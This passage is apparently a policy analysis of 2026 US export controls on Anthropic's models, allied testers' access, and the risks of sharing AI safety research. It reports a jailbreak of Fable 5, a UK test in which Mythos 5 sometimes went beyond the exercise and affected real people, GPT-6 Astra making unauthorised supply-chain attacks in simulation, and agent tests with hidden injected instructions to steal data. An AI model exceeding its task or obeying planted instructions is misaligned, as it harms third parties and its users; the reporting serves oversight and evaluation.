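On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on one company without making a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

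The EAR's definition of a foreign person includes organisations set up outside the United States as well as individuals. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a British government institute, as it did for a company in Beijing. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) confirms that the ban extended to nationals of allied countries. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

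Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so outsiders can check the order's scope against it. The reasons for the order are less clear. According to RUSI, Commerce cited the need to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the threat.

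Both sides agree that the dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarises the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made the model work as a cyber weapon and called the order a reluctant last resort.

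Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and produced only minor findings. In its own tests, many less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic's account is easier to check than the government's because the company named the models it used for comparison.

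Allied evaluators lost the right to use the models because the order covered all foreigners. According to the published evidence, no one had accused Britain or Australia of leaking or misusing the models.

Some observers suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The Department of War had named the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. If a quarrel with one company caused the restriction, the case is weak evidence of how Washington treats its allies. But in late June the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI then publicly confirmed that it was limiting the release at the government's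 request, though no export control order was involved.

### How the government eased and lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the passage quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

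Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American. A French engineer at one of these companies could therefore use Mythos 5 before an allied government's testers, unless the testers had a separate licence.

The order also directly hindered safety work. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use the models without a licence, while the company was trying to improve the safeguards that had prompted the order. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the underlying model could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

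A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. BIS had also reassessed the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

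Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add others, including international partners. The export order was no longer the reason for this limit. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

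When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated US government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised to lend them technical staff during tests, warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for their research. It made no similar promise to allied institutes. The settlement therefore strengthened the position of American evaluators and left British ones dependent on Anthropic's goodwill and the US government's consent.

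### Whether using a model remotely is an export

BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using hosted software remotely is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown's lawyers examined the order. In his letter, Lutnick nevertheless treated access to the models as requiring a licence.

The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

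The first provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied worldwide, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

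The government's safest defence of the order would be to treat it as a control on the model weights. An employee who can work directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, so the deemed-export rule could apply to foreign staff. But ordinary users never receive the weights, and neither do evaluators who send questions to a hosted model.

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat a model's answers as the export, since an answer containing attack code might count as controlled technology. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not name any category of answer.

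A third argument is that access slowly transfers the technology through "distillation", in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the finished version, which engineers can sometimes do with great effort. Yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. These are strong objections to the order as Lutnick wrote it, but they leave room for a narrower order aimed at distillation.

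Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The company's developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted in practice. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

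Congress has not clearly settled the question either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein infer from the bill that BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. The bill was still pending on 30 June, and there is no sign that it has since become law.

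The Commerce Department withdrew the order but did not give up the legal theory behind it, so allied evaluators cannot be sure that remote testing is outside export control. An evaluator could lose access during a test as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### Whether UK AISI had access from 12 to 30 June

No public document shows whether allied evaluators kept access, but the evidence suggests that they did not. The order covered foreign organisations and made no exception for governments. Anthropic said it had suspended access for "all users". American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but no British body did, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until the controls ended.

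The British government did not say publicly that its testers were still working on the models. Four days after the order, a minister in the Lords described access before release, using the past tense. By 22 June Britain and the EU were both lobbying for exemptions, and reports suggested that the Trump administration would refuse Britain's request (Chandler 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*). Britain's request may have concerned British users in general more than UK AISI.

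Commerce could still have granted the institute a licence without announcing it. The British government might not have mentioned it either, since it avoids discussing individual tests. When a member of parliament asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

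If the UK AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos 5, the interruption was short. It could presumably still analyse results it had already collected, and it was testing the model again in July, according to its own *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). As far as Anthropic had announced by then, it had restored the model only to American organisations, so the institute had access that most foreign organisations lacked.

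The July test shows what an outside evaluator can contribute. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour, and the two published their analyses together in October. If Washington had kept the June order in place through July, the institute would have needed a licence to run the test.

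### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. UK AISI did not receive it for testing before the launch, although comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report. The newspaper said this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

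In early September, OpenAI had not yet followed Anthropic in withholding a powerful model from the institute before release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

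The report is fairly strong because it has sources in both governments, but the text of the request is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to reporters. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

It is also unclear whether the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, but dates the request to September, and Anthropic had released the model on 1 September. Stan, drawing on Politico, reports only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic may have received an earlier request or limited the model for its own reasons.

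As reported, the request would have delayed British testing without banning it, but the delay could have defeated the purpose of a pre-release test. Under the June executive order, developers can give the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If a company launched its model soon after the American review, UK AISI might not be able to test it until the public was already using it. The developer could then no longer fix any faults UK AISI found before release.

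Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the withheld model "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered withholding the model a loss for safety because, he said, UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models. If he was right, putting the American review first gave the team with less capacity the earliest chance to find faults.

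The timing suggests that military cooperation does not guarantee civilian access. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Britain announced its new AI and autonomy partnership with the Pentagon, and the prime minister met Donald Trump in New York. The two armed forces were planning closer work on AI while the White House was, by these accounts, telling American companies to withhold their newest models from British testers.

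### The reported reversal and the later tests

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. It said UK AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and attributed the change to private lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is therefore mainly one newspaper's account.

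Later events fit that account but do not prove it. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network. It ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, access that ordinary customers do not normally get, so OpenAI very probably cooperated. However, the publication date does not establish when the institute first received GPT-6.2 Astra, and tests of OpenAI's models cannot show whether Anthropic resumed early access.

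Better evidence would be a statement from Anthropic or the institute that British testers had received a new Claude model before its release. The Next Web proposed much the same test in September, saying the exclusion would look like an exception if the company's next frontier model reached the institute in time.

### How other allies fared

There is less evidence about Australia, Canada and the EU, and some of it concerns ordinary users more than government testers. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, is the closest comparison with UK AISI. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later because of the order.

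| Country or body | Relation to AUKUS | From 12 to 30 June | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (UK AISI) | Member | No known exemption; access probably stopped | Tested Mythos 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra before release; no Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| Australia | Member | No known exemption | Fable 5 returned for general users; no clear public evidence of early access for government testers |
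| Canada | Non-member with its own ITAR exemption | Legion's developers lost access | Fable 5 returned for general users; no clear public evidence of early access for government testers |
| EU (ENISA) | Non-member | The EU lost the access it had just been offered | Began testing Mythos 5 in September, but lacked Mythos 5.1 |

In June the order treated all allied evaluators as foreign. This is evidence against the idea that members of a defence pact keep access when others lose it. Canada's much older exemption for military items did not help its users either.

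Britain had better access than the EU in 2026. It had Fable 5 and Mythos before release, while ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. UK AISI's experience and resources explain the difference better than AUKUS does. The institute had tested American models for years, and Bloomberg described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Australia is also in AUKUS, but there is no comparable evidence of early access there.

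The comparison with Australia is imperfect because its AI Safety Institute is new and may not have been ready to test these models. Australian officials may also have had access that neither government disclosed. Even so, Australia's experience does not support the claim that AUKUS membership is enough to secure access.

### Why the AUKUS exemption did not apply

The AUKUS exemption is part of the ITAR, but Commerce issued the June order under the EAR. So an Australian company could be an authorised user under the exemption and still be unable to use Fable 5.

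Commerce had itself eased the EAR for Australia and Britain in 2024, but that did not help either, because an "is informed" letter creates a separate licence requirement. Lutnick could have exempted the two countries, but the letter made no exception for them.

The September request had even less to do with the AUKUS rules because, by all accounts, it was not a licence requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI could comply by not sending a model to London, and no licence exemption forbids that.

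The episode counts heavily against the claim that a close military ally can rely on access to American frontier models. Britain is about as close an ally as the United States has, yet it had no visible protection from the June order and was the named target of the September request. The episode is not evidence that the AUKUS exemption fails at its own, narrower purpose.

If the US government had classified the models as military items, the AUKUS exemption might have helped UK AISI keep access, since it would probably have qualified as a recipient. But the State Department could have placed the models in the Munitions List's miscellaneous category, which the exemption excludes by default. British access would then have depended on a new decision by the US government.

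AUKUS could still have helped Britain indirectly. If the Telegraph is right, lobbying restored the institute's access within weeks. American officials may have listened more readily to a country whose forces work closely with theirs. However, no published account of the reversal mentions AUKUS, and Britain's intelligence ties with the United States would explain the same result.

After the June order, researchers at the University of Surrey advised countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. The published AUKUS rules contain no such guarantee for AI models, so Britain and Australia would have to negotiate one separately.

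## What sharing safety research with outsiders gives away

Some safety research could help a rival build stronger AI or attack someone else's, which is the main reason to keep it among allies. Bucknall and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to identify which research carries that risk. They focused on rivals such as the United States and China, and considered cooperation ranging from governments agreeing on common goals to researchers testing a model together.

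### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks:

- Joint research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of the computer networks that researchers study to estimate the danger from AI hacking.
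- It could let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rate four kinds of safety work against these risks: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared tools and computing facilities.

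| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

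Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly contain common knowledge, and nobody has to hand over a model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to favour themselves.

Verification confirms a claim about a system without improving the system. The parties can limit the checks to agreed facts, much as the Open Skies Treaty limits surveillance flights to sensors of a set resolution. But an inspector counting chips in a data centre might learn about the site's security, and a country could plant a flaw in a checking tool to help it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find bugs.

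Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing centre built for safety experiments could also train a harmful system, although the other partners would have a better chance of noticing. Testing software is safer to share, and an international network of safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean programs in a joint exercise.

The risk of sharing an evaluation depends heavily on what it tests. Rivals could work together on tests for false or biased statements without revealing much, but a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may require secret information from specialists. Testing a model jointly is also riskier than sharing a list of questions, because the partner may get privileged access to the model.

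None of the ratings is higher than moderate. They are researchers' judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh them against the benefits of cooperation. The categories are also broad. A bias test and a bioweapons test are both evaluations, but the gap in risk between them is probably larger than the gap between the average evaluation and the average protocol.

A few months earlier, the American research organisation RAND had taken a more cautious view in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which suggests that the United States might do best to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting instead. It adds that Americans could learn from these talks, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some incident reporting. RAND and Bucknall and colleagues therefore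 agree that protocols are fairly safe to discuss, but Bucknall and colleagues also consider some technical work suitable for rivals.

The US and China have since chosen the kind of cooperation that RAND preferred. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Such talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

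### Three ways a safety result can help a rival

A safety method can make a model more useful. Suppose a company trains an assistant on people's ratings so that it follows instructions more reliably. A rival's army could apply the same method to a planning assistant that its officers had found too erratic to use. RAND notes that the method works for any values, so it could teach a model to favour either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

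RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. A rival with more controllable AI might put it into more weapons while it was still unreliable, which could cause a military crisis. RAND also mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside, whose discoveries have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs are no safer, but they are especially useful to developers who cannot buy the best chips.

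A test can also show how to bring out a dangerous ability. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example: telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The same kind of technique works on dangerous tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites testers who raised performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use software tools and reason in steps. Without these techniques, evaluators would underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. But a rival who learned them could also get more out of its own models.

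Even a test without such techniques can help, because it gives developers a score to improve. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

Finally, a result can reveal a weakness in a system that people are already using. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users disguised the request with a simple code, which researchers discovered only after the model's release. A report on such a fault helps the developer fix it, but until then it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. A report on the kinds of jamming that make a military drone lose its way would pose a similar risk, and armed forces may take years to fix every drone.

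### Whether safety methods also raise capability

The case for keeping safety methods from rivals would be stronger if those methods usually made models more capable. Much of the evidence cited for that effect compares different models. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer may get better safety scores just by building a more capable model. This is a good reason to distrust some safety scores, but it does not show that safety research makes models more capable.

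More recent work suggests that the correlation depends on how researchers calculate the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The paper compared 20 models' scores with their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 (1 would mean that the two tests ranked the models identically) when the score counted accuracy on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted accuracy on the safe records alone. In another test, using fictional scenarios, models with more general knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

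Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can compare the same model before and after applying a safety method. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models less accurate on reasoning tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial text to a model's early training to improve its alignment had only a marginal effect on general capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one always reduces the other.

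Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a small model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving these abilities. They checked for losses in these abilities, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a method improved them.

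These experiments do not show that safety methods generally raise capability scores. RAND's comparison with seatbelts and brakes could still be right, because a model can become more useful without becoming better at mathematics. An army might prefer a slightly weaker model that follows instructions to a stronger one that does not. To test RAND's argument, researchers would have to study whether safer models lead organisations to use AI for riskier tasks, which benchmarks cannot measure.

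### Arguments for sharing anyway

Many safety methods are already public, and rivals can discover others for themselves. RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably find most of the same technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Automated research may shorten such leads. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents costing about $4 an hour each overtook the best ideas of experienced human researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the humans could not revise their ideas. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an American model, and worked on problems with ready-made tests. Still, a rival with similar agents might be able to replace a secret method in days rather than months if progress on the problem is this easy to measure. Secrecy would protect a lead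 for longer where nobody knows how to measure success.

Chen and colleagues published their code, and several of the models they made safer were Chinese, including a small one used for three of the ten problems and two much larger ones. Chinese developers and anyone who builds on their models can therefore use the work directly.

Sharing safety research with outsiders may be good for everyone, because an unsafe system can do damage far from the country that built it. RAND warns that a catastrophic AI accident in China could cause harm beyond its borders. *The Singapore Consensus*, whose contributors included researchers from leading Chinese universities and American AI companies, compares safety research with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. It gives the example of a country warning others that a new system could help criminals worldwide. It also says that methods for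 bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts interviewed before the September summit saw cyber security as a shared weakness on which the United States and China could cooperate. Hackers can use one country's AI to attack the other's hospitals or banks, so each government has a reason to want the other's models well protected.

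Whether to share a safety method with a rival depends on what the rival would do without it. If the rival would deploy its AI system anyway, sharing the method reduces the danger to everyone. If the rival would otherwise have kept the system in the laboratory, sharing the method could increase the danger by making it willing to deploy. Commercial chatbots mostly fit the first case, since companies already release them widely. Military AI is more likely to fit the second.

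### Sharing part of a result

Researchers can also release a result in part. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, testing methods and overall results |
| Public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who agree to conditions |
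| Delayed release | The fact that something is being withheld and why, with the material to follow when the risk falls |

When researchers find a weakness in a deployed system, they can delay publication until the developer has fixed it. When evaluators use techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities, they can often publish a score and redact the prompts that produced it. Neither delay nor redaction works well for a method that makes models more controllable, because the safety result is itself the information that helps a rival.

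Navaie proposes that a committee, including an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, decide what to withhold. Its members would have to describe who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a milder restriction would be enough. They would also set a date or condition for reviewing the decision and sign a public record of it. Others could appeal to a new committee. The procedure might be too slow for a company with only weeks to finish a test. But it would make researchers justify each restriction by what the material reveals, which export rules based on the recipient's nationality do not require.

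Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but the finding suggests that the field already has too little outside checking. If a safety result is wrong and only three countries may examine it, people could rely on it for longer before the error is found.

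### Where restriction has the best case

The case for restriction is weakest for papers and general methods, because most are public or easy to rediscover, and outsiders need them to make their own systems safer. A paper that explains how to bring out a dangerous ability in a model is an exception, but it can usually be shared without the sensitive part.

Test sets vary more in how much they would help a rival. Questions about bias or flattery would help little, but a bank of weapons questions with expert answers could help a great deal. Evaluators also have reason to keep their tests from American developers as well as Chinese ones, because a model's score no longer means much if it was trained on the questions.

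Confidential results are more sensitive because they can combine a dangerous ability, the technique that brought it out and a weakness that nobody has fixed. Of everything safety researchers produce, these details most warrant protection, but not everything in the report does. Another country's safety institute could learn from a warning that a model is unusually good at hacking, even without the prompts that proved it.

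Access to an unreleased model is easier to control. The developer can watch what the tester does and end the access at any time, although the tester will still remember any weakness they found. Technical protections could further reduce the risk of giving access. *The Singapore Consensus* describes testing systems in which evaluators cannot directly reach a model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. Researchers know such systems are possible but still have to make them practical.

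The case for restriction is strongest for the weights of the most capable models, because anyone with a copy can keep it and remove its safeguards. Some research on a model's inner workings needs the weights, but the developer could run those experiments itself or invite outside researchers to its offices. Keeping weights secret therefore hinders safety research less than keeping methods secret, and prevents more harm.

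### Whether pact membership tracks the risk

Bucknall and colleagues note that the usual checks on research partners cover things like their identity, their military links and whether the subject is on a control list. Few consider how a particular technology could help a rival. The AUKUS exemption has the same gap, because it depends mainly on who the recipient is, where they are and which military category the item belongs to.

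If the software for a drone swarm is eligible for the exemption, an American company needs no licence to send a full unclassified report on how that software fails under jamming to any of the hundreds of authorised users in Australia and Britain. A German laboratory would need permission to receive even a short extract that revealed far less, if the extract contained controlled technical data.

There is a reason for the difference, since the danger of sharing a result also depends on how well the recipient protects it. The governments vet authorised users, so pact membership is a useful, if rough, sign that a recipient will keep detailed reports on weapons safe. The rules also depend partly on the subject, since information about biological and nuclear weapons is on the Excluded Technologies List and is held back even from members.

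Membership is a much poorer guide for research on commercial models. A jailbreak or a technique for bringing out a model's hacking ability can be dangerous without belonging to any military category. The usual argument for secrecy concerns rivals, but AUKUS also excludes friendly countries. The analyses by RAND and by Bucknall and colleagues give no reason to think that a Japanese or German institute would misuse a safety result more readily than an Australian one. Each new recipient adds some risk of a leak, including each new authorised user in Australia.

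Nationality is also a poor guide to commercial rivalry. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are American, so export controls are unlikely to explain why they did not reach one.

In September 2026, Washington did not decide what to share strictly by alliance. It agreed on an incident channel with China in the same week Politico reported that Washington had asked for new models to be kept from British testers. A warning about an accident gives away much less than early access to a model, so a government can safely send such a warning to a rival even when it may not want to give an ally early access.

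A better rule would depend on both what a result reveals and whether the recipient can protect it. A committee like the one Navaie proposes could judge the content, and AUKUS-style vetting could cover the recipient, wherever it was based. The licence rules for biological tests come closer to this than AUKUS does, because they favour countries that control the same pathogens. A similar arrangement for AI could admit a Japanese or Swiss institute that protected sensitive test results well, without its country joining a military pact.

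## How safety research reaches countries outside the pacts

Researchers in Japan and Germany already receive a lot of AI safety research without belonging to AUKUS. They can read the same papers and use the same free software as everyone else. Their governments also exchange testing methods with AUKUS members through an international network and bilateral agreements. Exclusion from a defence pact would hardly matter if these civilian channels carried everything outsiders needed.

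### Papers and free software

Safety researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, before peer review, so outsiders do not have to wait for a journal. Government testers also publish a lot. According to its blog, UK AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it reported that filtering the training data of open biology models worked as a safeguard but might not survive further training. It has also published an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models. Readers in Singapore or Beijing have the same access to this public work as readers in Canberra.

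Software gives outsiders more than a paper does, because they can run the test themselves. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for evaluating models. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site on public-sector software, the toolkit has three parts. A dataset holds the prompts and target answers, "solvers" put the prompts to the model, and "scorers" turn the model's answers into a result. Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. UK AISI later released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it, so a team in Seoul could test a Korean model in much the same way as UK AISI tests American ones.

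On 18 June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which it describes as a record of the methods and practices it developed while testing frontier models. It also published parts of the research code behind its evaluations. It released these tools during the June order, when British testers probably could not use Anthropic's newest models.

Researchers who have the tools to test a model may still lack access to one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with African languages, users or institutions. None documented access to the inner workings of a proprietary model or to any model before its release, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release it. Several depended on free computing credits that expire. One test of African languages drew on five short-term sources, and its team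 had to apply for each separately.

Useful work can still be cheap. A South African team in the same sample built and ran a test on university hardware and rented computing, with no outside funding. But the team evaluated models that were already available, and companies decide who can test the models they have not released.

Evaluators also withhold some sensitive material, even when they favour openness. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for detailed reporting in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry (ISED). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute makes an exception for weapons and cyber test sets and for insights into jailbreaks.

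### The network of government institutes

Governments coordinate their testing methods mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany has no seat of its own, and China is not a member.

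The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights were already public. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the aim was to compare testing methods, not to produce new safety results. The second, in February 2025, covered cyber security and models' answers in ten languages.

The third test, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the other, on cyber security (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

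In Singapore's part, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others began with an innocent request, but a file or website that the agent opened contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed. The testers simulated all the tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Two other models then judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers made their own assessments.

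The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually too lenient. These figures come from a single run of a fairly small set of tasks, so they are better evidence about the testing method than about the models.

The Canadian team found that, with innocent requests, the agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agents were often just worse at carrying out the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An English-only test would have missed this problem, and someone who looked only at the score could mistake incompetence for a working safeguard.

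In the cyber security part, members tested two openly released models on simulated hacking tasks while varying the prompts, tools and settings. Signs of faults in the test machines appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Any government that builds such tests can use this finding, whether or not it took part.

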